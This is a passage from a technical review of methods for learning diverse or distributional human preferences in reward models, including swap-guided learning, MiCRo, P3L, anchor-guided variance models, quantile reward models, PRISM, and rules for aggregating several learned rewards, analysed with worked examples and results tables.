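Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning, invents an opposite for each annotator by exchanging the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. The mirror image of someone with weight $+3$ is someone with weight $-3$. In a run on Pets that didn't collapse, Kim and Kim noticed that swapping the answers reversed the sign of the encoder's mean, $\mu$, and left its log-variances, $\ell$, almost unchanged. They add a loss that encourages this pattern:

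$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones. An encoder that ignores the choices produces the same mean for an annotator and their mirror image, so the first term is close to its maximum of 1 unless that mean is close to zero. The term falls to zero when the two means point in opposite directions.

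The method also uses a normalising flow, which lets the distribution over $z$ take shapes other than a Gaussian. The flow shifts $z$ using the information that reverses when the answers are swapped, and rescales it using the information that stays the same. The method then uses $z$ to adjust each entry of the response's vector with a separate multiplier and offset, whereas VPL joined $z$ to that vector.

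| Dataset | Llama 3 model | Single reward | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3 billion parameters | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | 8 billion parameters | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-2 | 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UF-P-4 | 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UF-P-4 | 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

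The improvement is modest on UF-P-4 and about one point on UF-P-2. Preventing collapse is evidently easier than predicting individual choices well, since the larger model reached only 62.2% accuracy with 96% of its units active.

Tests of the separate parts suggest that the flow contributes most to accuracy. With the larger model on UF-P-4, no version without the flow exceeded 57.2%. The flow alone reached 59.1%, and adding either the mirror loss or the new way of using $z$ raised this to about 62.1%. Kim and Kim's explanation, that a one-peaked Gaussian is too limited, doesn't follow from these results, because a nonlinear decoder can already produce several reward functions from such a Gaussian. The flow also changes how the networks learn and gives them direct access to the mirrored answers. When Kim and Kim replaced it with a standard flow that doesn't separate the two kinds of information,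 accuracy fell to 60.6%.

The mirrored annotator can also be someone who doesn't exist. If both groups want accurate answers, the opposite of a person who wants short, accurate answers is one who wants long, inaccurate ones. The mirror loss trains the encoder to reserve part of the latent space for such people. This may do little harm because the loss has a very small weight in training, but the benchmarks do not test its effect separately.

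### MiCRo: learning reward functions first and routing later

The methods so far infer a person's preferences only from their answers. *MiCRo* instead learns several reward functions from anonymous comparisons, then chooses among them using a description of what the user wants.

Its first stage fits the mixture of Bradley-Terry models introduced earlier, in which the mixing weights depend on the prompt. In the main experiments, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters stays fixed. Each component is a linear function of that model's features, and a small network called the router computes the mixing weights from the prompt. An extra term in the loss favours equal weights to keep one component from getting most of the weight.

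The second stage adds context, such as an instruction to value clarity, to the prompt. For each labelled comparison, it updates the weight of component $k$ according to

$$\alpha_k^{\text{new}} \propto \alpha_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau},$$

where $L_k$ is the component's loss on that comparison and $\tau$ here controls the size of the update. With $\tau = 1$ this is the E-step of EM, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the update more confident. The router then learns to produce the updated shares from the prompt and context, so that it can choose components for later users who supply a description but no comparisons.

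Anonymous comparisons generally can't determine such a mixture, and letting the shares depend on the prompt gives the model even more ways to fit the comparisons. The components may still be useful because they share the features of a strong reward model, but context is needed to determine which component suits whom. In the experiments, the second stage used 50 labelled comparisons per criterion, for a total of 450 for RPR and 250 for HelpSteer2.

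The routed mixture does not make full use of its components. It reached 82.2% on RPR and 78.3% on HelpSteer2, as reported earlier, while the best single component for each criterion averaged 92.1% and 81.1%, although choosing that component by its test score makes these figures optimistic. *MiCRo* also tested HyRe, which reweights a set of reward functions according to how well they predict a user's labelled answers. With 16 labelled comparisons per criterion, HyRe reached 89.7% on RPR and 78.8% on HelpSteer2 using the same components. These comparisons were therefore more informative than a written criterion on RPR and about as informative on HelpSteer2.

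Routing's advantage over a single reward also depends on the training data. With training data from HelpSteer2 and test data from RPR, routing predicted 81.3% of choices and a single reward predicted 77.5%. With training data from preference-700K, a much larger general dataset, the figures were 81.1% and 80.0%. The single reward scored 65.9% when trained on RPR's own data, but the researchers had removed unanimous pairs from that data, so the result exaggerates how badly a single reward would do with ordinary data.

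### Building rewards from shared parts

Another approach writes each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few functions that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x, y) = a_{i1}\, b_1(x, y) + \dots + a_{iM}\, b_M(x, y).$$

If $b_1$ measures detail and $b_2$ measures humour, the learner needs only two coefficients for a new user, however many parameters the functions contain. Similarly, PAL (Chen et al., ICLR 2025) builds each person's preferences from a small number of shared prototypes. It learns the weight of each prototype from answers labelled as coming from the same person.

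*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that is meant to learn the shared parts without annotator identifiers. P3L trains a network, without using any votes, to turn each recorded movement of a simulated robot into a vector. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected movement's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and P3L keeps each direction and its opposite as possible preferences. A version of HyRe weights these directions using a new user's answers.

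The limit on what anonymous votes can reveal about equal, opposed groups also applies to P3L. Reversing a vote only reverses the sign of the difference vector. These signs affect PCA only through the average difference it subtracts, which is zero if the groups are equal and opposite. The shared directions then depend only on how the recorded movements differ, so only the new user's own answers separate the groups. This can succeed if people disagree about the largest differences between movements, but PCA could miss a small difference that people care about a lot.

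P3L also averages over a user's answers instead of adding up the evidence. Suppose the shared direction has length one and a user always picks the more detailed of two responses that are one unit apart. The weights are then 73% for more detail and 27% for less, whether the user has given one answer or a hundred. The estimated preference has the right direction, but its strength stays at 0.46, the difference between the two weights.

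Kalra and colleagues also tested a version with identifiers, which trains the network to place movements close together if the same annotator liked them. In their simulated kitchen, each user wants the robot to do one particular task. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choices and how often the resulting policy completed that user's task.

| Possible tasks | P3L, anonymous: choices | Success | P3L, with identifiers: choices | Success | VPL: choices | Success |
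|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 33% | 100% | 83% | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 83% | 24% | 84% | 80% | 51% | 13% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% | 78% | 66% | 52% | 10% |

The anonymous version predicted choices much better than VPL, which was at about chance level. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL also collapsed in their larger, longer tasks. But better prediction did not reliably produce better behaviour. With two tasks, the anonymous version predicted 90% of choices but completed the right task slightly less often than VPL. With three tasks, identifiers added only about one point of prediction accuracy but more than tripled the success rate. A policy reaches situations that the comparisons never covered, where small errors in the reward can matter a great deal.

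### Inferring a reward without further training

A transformer can also adapt to a person by taking their comparisons as input and predicting their next choice, without changing its parameters. Sun and colleagues study this in-context adaptation for rewards that are linear in known features. Like VPL, the method needs several comparisons from each person, but it has no separate latent user variable.

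They argue that this kind of adaptation is impossible for some new people from binary choices alone, even with unlimited data. Their theorem is about a network with a single layer of linear attention. The network averages the feature differences from a person's comparisons, each multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$ according to the choice, and applies a fixed linear transformation to this average to estimate the reward weights.

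For one-unit comparisons, the average approaches $\tanh(w/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.91 for a weight of 3 and 0.995 for a weight of 6. A network trained on annotators with weights of $\pm 3$ learns to multiply the average by 3.31. It then estimates a weight of 1.5 for a new user whose true weight is 1, and 3.3 for one whose true weight is 6, and collecting more answers from them does not correct these errors.

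The average still determines the weight, however, because it takes a different value for each one. With unlimited answers, a nonlinear step, $w = 2\,\text{artanh}(\text{average})$, would recover the weight exactly. The same holds with several features, as long as the comparisons vary in every direction. Ordinary logistic regression on the new user's answers also works. The limit in the theorem therefore comes from this simple network, not from binary choices or transformers in general.

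Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, because a quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference. This could help when choices are so consistent that they alone reveal little about the strength of the preference. But when people compare texts, response time also depends on length, so an annotator who is slow to choose a detailed answer may just have had more to read.

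### Separate groups or continuous variation

The simplest way to use linked answers is to cluster the annotators and fit one reward function to each cluster. The number of answers needed depends on how far apart the groups are. The table is for two equal groups with known weights, where each annotator is assigned to a group by the majority of their one-unit choices.

| Answers per annotator | Wrong group, weights +3 and −3 | Wrong group, weights +1 and −1 |
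|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 17.8% |
| 9 | Less than 0.01% | 6.5% |

Clustering assigns each annotator to a single group even when the assignment is uncertain, so wrong assignments cause errors in the reward functions. A mixture model avoids this by keeping a probability that the annotator belongs to each group.

If preferences vary continuously, there are no correct clusters to find. Suppose annotators' weights on detail have mean zero and standard deviation 3, and a new annotator's true weight is $+1$. If each comparison is between options that differ by one unit of detail, the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is about 0.8 after eight comparisons and about 0.4 after 32. A learner that assumes two clusters, at $+3$ and $-3$, would need far fewer answers to choose between them, but its estimate would be wrong by at least 2.

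A latent user variable can represent separate groups or gradual variation, because the decoder can change sharply in one part of the latent space and smoothly in another, but the learner has to discover the right shape from the data. Shared functions also allow gradual variation, but the range of preferences they can represent depends on how they are combined. For example, if all coefficients are positive and add up to one, prototypes at $+3$ and $-3$ cannot represent a person with a weight of $+5$.

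Averaging rewards gives different predictions from averaging choice probabilities. A 70/30 average of rewards with weights $+3$ and $-3$ on detail has a weight of 1.2, so it predicts that the annotator will choose the fuller response 77% of the time when the two responses differ by one unit of detail, and 99% of the time when they differ by four. A 70/30 mixture of the two choice probabilities, as in *MiCRo*, predicts 68% and 70%. The mixture represents uncertainty about which of two strong tastes a person has, while the averaged reward represents one person with a mild taste for detail. A system that treats this uncertainty as a mild taste may settle on a compromise when it should ask another question.

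### What a new user has to supply

| Method | Data for training | What a new user supplies | Can the training data reveal two equal, opposed groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL and swap-guided learning | Several linked answers per person | Up to 8 answers in the language tests | Yes |
| *MiCRo* | Anonymous answers, then answers labelled with context | A description of what they want | Only with the context |
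| PAL | Several linked answers per person | Answers | Yes |
| P3L, anonymous version | Anonymous answers | Answers, 30 in tests with unfamiliar preferences | No, the new user's answers must do so |
| In-context adaptation | Several linked answers per person | Answers | Yes |

A few answers per user can be enough because the model has already learned from training how users' preferences tend to differ. Using even fewer can remove most of the benefit. In the main UF-P-4 tests, with up to eight answers per user, swap-guided learning with the smaller Llama model was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single reward shared by all users. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four answers, the advantage fell to 1.2 points.

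Better questions can partly compensate. Poddar and colleagues choose sets of questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about $z$. For their control tasks, they report the same performance with half as many questions in the main text, while in the appendix about two selected questions do as well as eight random ones. A question that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about $z$, even if it is informative about quality. The researchers select the questions once, after training, so every new user can receive the same short questionnaire.

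The language version of VPL can take a varying number of answers per user because it combines them with self-attention, and its UF-P-4 training data contained between two and eight per user. Kalra and colleagues object that VPL requires a fixed number of answers, which is true of the version they tested.

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated users. The "users" in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are criteria that GPT-4 scored, and each simulated robot user has a programmed goal. The HelpSteer2 ratings in *MiCRo* come from people, but its "users" are also criteria, such as helpfulness, and the researchers wrote part of the context. Sun and colleagues include data on real human decisions, but these are choices between simple options, which are easier to model than choices between long texts. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that large, realistic datasets of diverse users did not exist in 2024.

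Such users are easier for these methods than people are, because they apply one criterion to everything and there are only a few kinds of them. Some tests add random errors, and VPL still beat a single reward when Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of a user's answers. That is slightly more than the 20% error rate that would explain the results of the three-day retest described earlier. But random errors don't simulate a person who wants short answers at work and detailed ones at home. The reward network can represent that person's preferences because it also receives the prompt, but a questionnaire only about work would give the encoder no information about what the person wants at home.

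## Can a reward model predict a spread of scores for each response?

A system can adapt to a person only if it has some of that person's answers or a description of what they want. Without either, a reward model can still estimate how much people would disagree about a response if it outputs a distribution of scores instead of a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023, conference version 2024) trains such models on ordinary anonymous comparisons. The spread it estimates comes from hidden context, so it can stay wide however much data there is, unlike a posterior over a model's parameters.

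### Learning a distribution from comparisons

The mean-and-variance version gives each response $y$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. To predict a choice, it draws a score for each response independently and assumes that the annotator picks the one with the higher score. The difference between two independent Gaussian scores is also Gaussian, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(A) - \mu(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right),$$

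where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the annotator picked A, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, and the network outputs a probability $p_i(y)$ for each of them. The loss has the same form, with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i > j} p_i(A)\, p_j(B) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i(A)\, p_i(B).$$

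The second term splits ties evenly. This version can represent two peaks, and in favourable cases comparisons can reveal them. Suppose half of the annotators give a response a score of $+3$, half give it $-3$, and all of them agree on the scores of some other responses. If annotators always choose the response they score higher, the contested response wins half of its comparisons against a response with an agreed score of $-2$, and also half against one with an agreed score of $+2$. This means that no annotator's score for it lies between those values. The paper's synthetic test was a favourable case because hidden context affected only a fifth of the responses. The models correctly gave those responses a wide spread.

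When the two groups in the running example are equally large, there are no such reference points, and every comparison splits 50/50. Any distribution fits these data as long as all the responses share it. The categorical version's training loss includes a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores, so it would learn a flat distribution with no peaks. It would learn the same distribution from annotators who have no preference.

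To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the paper uses explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}_y[s(y)^2]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the mean score varies between responses, and the extra term in the denominator is the average variance within a response. A value near 1 means that almost all the variation in scores comes from differences between responses.

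A low $r^2$ can result from random choices even when all annotators want the same thing. Suppose they all want more detail and compare responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2. If the model gives every response the same spread, $r^2$ is about 0.79 when the shared weight is $+3$ but about 0.34 when it is $+1$, because annotators with the smaller weight choose more randomly. $r^2$ is therefore easier to interpret when compared with its value on a similar dataset without the suspected conflict.

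### The HH-RLHF test

The paper made that comparison with HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The prompt usually reveals the criterion in the original data, because the harmlessness half consists mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

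The mean-and-variance version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on data labelled for helpfulness and 0.77 on data labelled for harmlessness, but only 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, $r^2$ was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected a large conflict that the researchers had deliberately strengthened, but the test doesn't show how small a conflict they could detect.

The researchers then collected 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They scored each response by either the mean of its predicted distribution or the 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a Gaussian this quantile is $\mu - 2.33s$, so a wider spread lowers the response's score.

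| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
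| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful in the narrow sense, so it does well on one criterion and badly on the other, and the model gives it a wide spread of scores. Scoring by a low quantile penalizes that spread. The categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 60 pairs when using its mean and in 25 when using its quantile, compared with 47 for the standard model. These reward models were based on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

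### Two errors of independent Gaussian scores

If half of the annotators score a response at $+3$ and the other half at $-3$, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 0, a score that nobody gives, and its 1% quantile is about $-7$, whereas the true 1% quantile is $-3$. Quantile scoring with the Gaussian would therefore rank this response below one that everybody scores at $-4$, although it would rank higher under the true distribution.

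The error goes the other way for small minorities. If 98% of annotators give a score of $+3$ and 2% give $-3$, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance has its 1% quantile at about $+0.9$, while the true quantile is still $-3$. A developer who uses a low quantile of the Gaussian to protect a small group would give that group much less protection than intended.

The second error comes from drawing the two scores independently. Suppose everyone finds response A better than B by 0.2, but people's scores for both responses vary with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some people dislike long answers and both responses are long. People who always choose the response they like more would all choose A. The formula predicts that A wins only 53% of the time, because it compares one person's score for A with what may be another person's score for B:

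$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}}\right) \approx 0.53.$$

Allowing more peaks doesn't remove this error. Suppose each response has two equally large peaks six units apart, one for people who like long answers and one for people who don't. Drawing the two responses' scores independently then gives A a 75% chance of winning. The model can fit the unanimous choices only by making the spreads small compared with the 0.2 gap, but that would hide a real division over length, which comparisons with shorter responses would reveal. When trained on both kinds of comparison, the model learns a spread that is a compromise between them and doesn't measure how much people's scores vary.

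### What the anchors fix

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot determine the means and spreads of the Gaussian model. In their first proposition, they identify two changes that leave every predicted choice the same. Adding the same constant to all the means has no effect because the constant cancels in the numerator of the formula for $P(A \succ B)$. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number has no effect because that number cancels between the numerator and denominator.

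Neither change affects the order of responses, whether a developer ranks them by mean or by a quantile. Rescaling does affect some uses, such as flagging every response whose spread exceeds a fixed cutoff, or training a policy with a KL penalty of fixed strength. But these symmetries can't explain why a Gaussian model would predict choices badly. Fang and colleagues nevertheless take the Gaussian model's performance, which is similar to the Bradley-Terry model's, as support for adding constraints.

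A more damaging ambiguity appears when annotators from the 70/30 population compare responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2. The Gaussian model can match all three choice rates exactly, but only if it gives either the least or the most detailed response a standard deviation at least eight times that of each of the others. Both fits predict the same choices, but scoring by the 1% quantile would rank whichever response has the large standard deviation last.

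Fang and colleagues resolve such ambiguities with "anchor" labels, which record whether a response's score exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Under the Gaussian model, $\mu - \tau_k = s z_k$ for each threshold. These are two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

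If 84% of scores exceed $-1$ and 50% exceed $+1$, then $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The training loss is the loss on comparisons plus the cross-entropy of the three possible labels (below both thresholds, between them, or above both).

The solution depends on the scores being Gaussian. If 70% of annotators give a response $+3$ and 30% give it $-3$, then 70% of scores exceed $-1$ and 70% exceed $+1$. The denominator $z_1 - z_2$ is then zero, so no Gaussian fits. The raw labels are more informative here than a Gaussian model because they show that 30% of scores are low, 70% are high and none are in the middle.

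The error in the estimates is also guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset, $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true functions are. This is the best possible rate under such general assumptions, but it is very slow for language models, which have many features. With $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 2$, halving the error would take about $2^{52}$ times as much data.

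### Where the anchor labels come from

In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew each response's anchor labels from its own score distribution, and their method recovered both the means and the spreads. In their language experiments, an outside system instead gives each response one score, and the labels record whether that score is above the 25th percentile of the training data and whether it is above the 75th. This system is either Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek-V4 models that grade responses on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

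One fixed score per response doesn't show how people's scores vary. If the network could predict these labels perfectly, $q_1$ and $q_2$ would be 0 or 1 for every response, and training on the labels alone would shrink every spread towards zero. In practice, the spread learned from the anchors reflects how hard the outside score is to predict from the network's features. Training on the anchors also helps the network learn which responses are good, whether or not it helps estimate the spread.

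The four training datasets were MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The "votes" in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. The researchers discarded pairs with evenly split votes from all four datasets. The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 1 billion parameters on RewardBench and PPE-P, two benchmarks of pairwise choices. The Bradley-Terry models here learned from the share of votes for each response.

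| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 56.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
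| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| PersonalLLM | RewardBench | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 58.4% |

Skywork's anchors raised accuracy or left it unchanged in every row, while those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes lowered it. The largest gain, on MultiPref, started from a Bradley-Terry model that did worse than guessing. Training on majority verdicts instead of vote shares was alone enough to reach 58.6% there. Results for larger models were also mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered it on PPE-P from 59.3% to 58.2%. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model scored 88.2% on RewardBench, and the three anchored versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%.

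The outside systems are strong judges. In results that appear to show them working alone, Skywork scored 93.1% on RewardBench and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 81.7%. Some anchored models did better than the system that supplied their anchors, so they weren't just copying it. However, Fang and colleagues did not train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same outside scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from fixing the mean and variance and how much from the extra information about quality.

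They also used the learned distributions to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses. Scoring by lower quantiles led to better picks, as judged by UltraRM, a separate reward model. Because UltraRM gives each response a single score, this result suggests that the spread helps to avoid the original reward model's errors, but it doesn't show that the spread tracks disagreement between people.

### Quantiles of ratings

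A single Gaussian has only one peak, whatever labels it is fitted to. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) predicts 19 quantiles of the score, from 5% to 95%, rather than assuming the distribution's shape. The method learns from ratings on 19 criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, so it avoids the arbitrary constants that comparisons leave in people's scores.

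Quantile regression finds each quantile by penalizing high and low predictions differently. For the 5% quantile, a prediction that is too high is penalized 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the total penalty is lowest when 5% of ratings fall below the prediction. If half of a response's ratings are 0.2 and half are 0.8, the quantiles below 50% are all 0.2 and those above it are all 0.8, and this jump represents the two peaks.

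A second network looks at the prompt and gives each criterion $m$ a weight $g_m$. Dorka calls the result a mixture, but the formula averages the quantiles:

$$Q(t) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(t),$$

where $Q_m(t)$ is the score at quantile level $t$ for criterion $m$. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, with no disagreement about either, and the two weights are equal. A mixture would have peaks at 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, so a conflict between criteria produces one peak in the middle.

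The formula can also show a division between raters that doesn't exist in their overall scores. If half of the raters give a response 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the other half do the reverse, every rater's average is 0.5. But the distribution for each criterion has peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, and so does the distribution the formula produces by averaging their quantiles. This happens because the formula in effect assumes that a rater who gives one of the lowest ratings on one criterion also gives one of the lowest on all the others.

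So the peaks don't represent criteria, and they probably don't represent groups of people either. Dorka didn't train on conflicting labels for the same response, leaving that to future work, so the spread mostly reflects how much ratings vary among responses with similar features. None of the experiments checks whether any predicted distribution has more than one peak.

The method scored 91.2 on RewardBench, and ArmoRM, which predicts one number per criterion, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that better handling of conflicting annotations explains the difference, but a gap of 0.4 points could have many causes, so the accuracy results don't settle the question either. Dorka also trained a language model to avoid low predicted scores, and the low quantiles of those scores rose while the mean stayed similar. But the same reward model scored the responses in both training and evaluation, so people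 might not see the same improvement.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, which has no connection with the PRISM survey, give each response a mixture of Gaussians. Their main model has eight components on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. In the first stage of training, the components all have equal weight and learn from comparisons. Component $k$ predicts that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

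$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mu_k(A) - \mu_k(B)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(A)^2 + s_k(B)^2\big)}}\right).$$

A large spread moves the prediction towards 50% and reduces that comparison's effect on the component's means. Each component can therefore specialise in comparisons it predicts well. In the second stage, a router learns to weight the components according to the prompt and any stated criterion, as in *MiCRo*.

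After training, Zhou and colleagues examined which criteria each component predicted best. One did well on humour and storytelling, another on rigour and factual accuracy, and two others on complexity and verbosity. The router also gave the components for rigour and accuracy more weight when those were the stated criteria. The components therefore correspond roughly to criteria. The analysis did not use annotators' identities, so it does not show whether the components also correspond to groups of people. The sharpest opposition between components appeared on RPR, a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses under an alternative criterion.

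On average, PRISM predicted 83.2% of choices on RPR and 79.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 82.2% and 78.3% for *MiCRo*. The differences were larger on some individual attributes. On HelpSteer2, PRISM was about six points better at predicting correctness and six points worse at predicting helpfulness.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the components' means as differences in preference and their spreads as ignorance. The spreads were about 25% larger on RewardBench than on test data similar to the training data, which fits that interpretation. But their derivation shows that a component's spread also grows when labels contradict its prediction, so the spread may be wide because annotators disagree, even on a familiar kind of prompt.

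The positions of the peaks are harder to interpret because the first stage uses only differences within a component, which leaves the zero point of each component's scores arbitrary. The second stage, however, can score the chosen response with one component and the rejected response with another. Suppose responses A and B have one unit of detail each, and two equally likely components both score A 0.2 higher for accuracy but put weights of $+3$ and $-3$ on detail. Ignoring the components' own spreads, the second stage predicts that A wins 75% of the time. Adding 6 to all the means of the second component raises the prediction to 100% and merges each response's two peaks into one. Whether a response appears to divide opinion therefore depends partly on the arbitrary zero points.

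Zhou and colleagues trained language models with rewards from PRISM. Models trained with the full mixture scored higher on the Arena-Hard benchmark than those trained with a standard reward model (3.75 against 2.3 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 20.2 against 19.1 for Qwen3-4B). The reason is unclear because the published reward formula squares the difference between a response's scores and those of a baseline. Taken literally, it would reward a response as much for being worse than the baseline as for being better, so the code presumably does something else.

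### Grades from several people

Ordered grades are another way to allow several peaks. According to Fang and colleagues, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a categorical reward model with coarse quality labels, such as good, normal and bad. Such a model could give a response one peak at "good" and another at "bad". These peaks are levels of quality and don't by themselves identify groups or criteria. If each response has only one label, two peaks may just reflect the model's uncertainty about which label the response would get.

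To find out whether the peaks correspond to different people, developers need grades from several people for the same response. For example, if two equal groups have scores of $+3$ and $-3$, and scores between $-1$ and $+1$ count as "normal", nobody would grade the response "normal". A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would predict that 26% of people would. Under that Gaussian, five people would all avoid the middle grade 22% of the time, and ten people would do so 5% of the time. Distinguishing the two groups from the Gaussian therefore takes about ten grades for a single response, although a model can combine evidence from many similar responses. Recording who gave each grade would then show whether the peaks represent groups.

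## Which reward should be optimised once several have been learned?

A mixture fitted to the running example has two reward functions. One gives detail a weight of $+3$ and accounts for 70% of the annotators' answers, and the other gives it a weight of $-3$ and accounts for 30%. This describes how annotators disagree, but it doesn't determine how detailed a chatbot's answers should be. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. Even giving every party equal weight is a normative choice.

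One option is to maximise a weighted average of the components' rewards:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_m \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The mixing weights are the obvious choice for $\lambda_m$. But they are shares of answers, so a group can have a large one just because its members answered more questions. A developer can instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

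$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_m\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If different people can receive different answers, the developer can train a separate policy on each reward function $r_m$ with the usual objective.

Another option is to keep a set of policies whose distribution matches the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions that rank A above B should have 70% of the total weight.

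### How much detail each rule produces

Suppose every prompt has three possible responses, with detail levels 0, 1 and 2, and the starting policy chooses each with probability 1/3. Subtracting each group's average reward under the starting policy gives a response with detail level $d$ a reward of $3(d-1)$ for the majority and $-3(d-1)$ for the minority.

| Rule | Best policy without a penalty | Average detail with τ = 1 |
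|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 70/30 | Always level 2 | 1.65 |
| Worst-off group | Any policy with an average level of 1 | 1.00 |
| Separate policy for the majority | Always level 2 | 1.95 |
| Separate policy for the minority | Always level 0 | 0.05 |

The weighted average puts a weight of $+1.2$ on detail, so optimising it adds detail, as the majority prefers, and only the penalty limits how much. Under the worst-off rule, more detail than the starting average hurts the minority and less hurts the majority, so with the penalty the best policy is the starting policy. This result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes and would be the same with a 99/1 split.

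The worst-off rule depends on the constant in each group's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. If a response with no detail had zero reward for every group, the minority would be the worst-off group under any policy that ever gave a more detailed response. The rule would then train the model on the minority's reward alone, and the average level would fall to 0.05. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to choose the baseline from which to measure each group's reward. The weighted average does not require this choice, because adding constants to the rewards does not change which policy maximises it.

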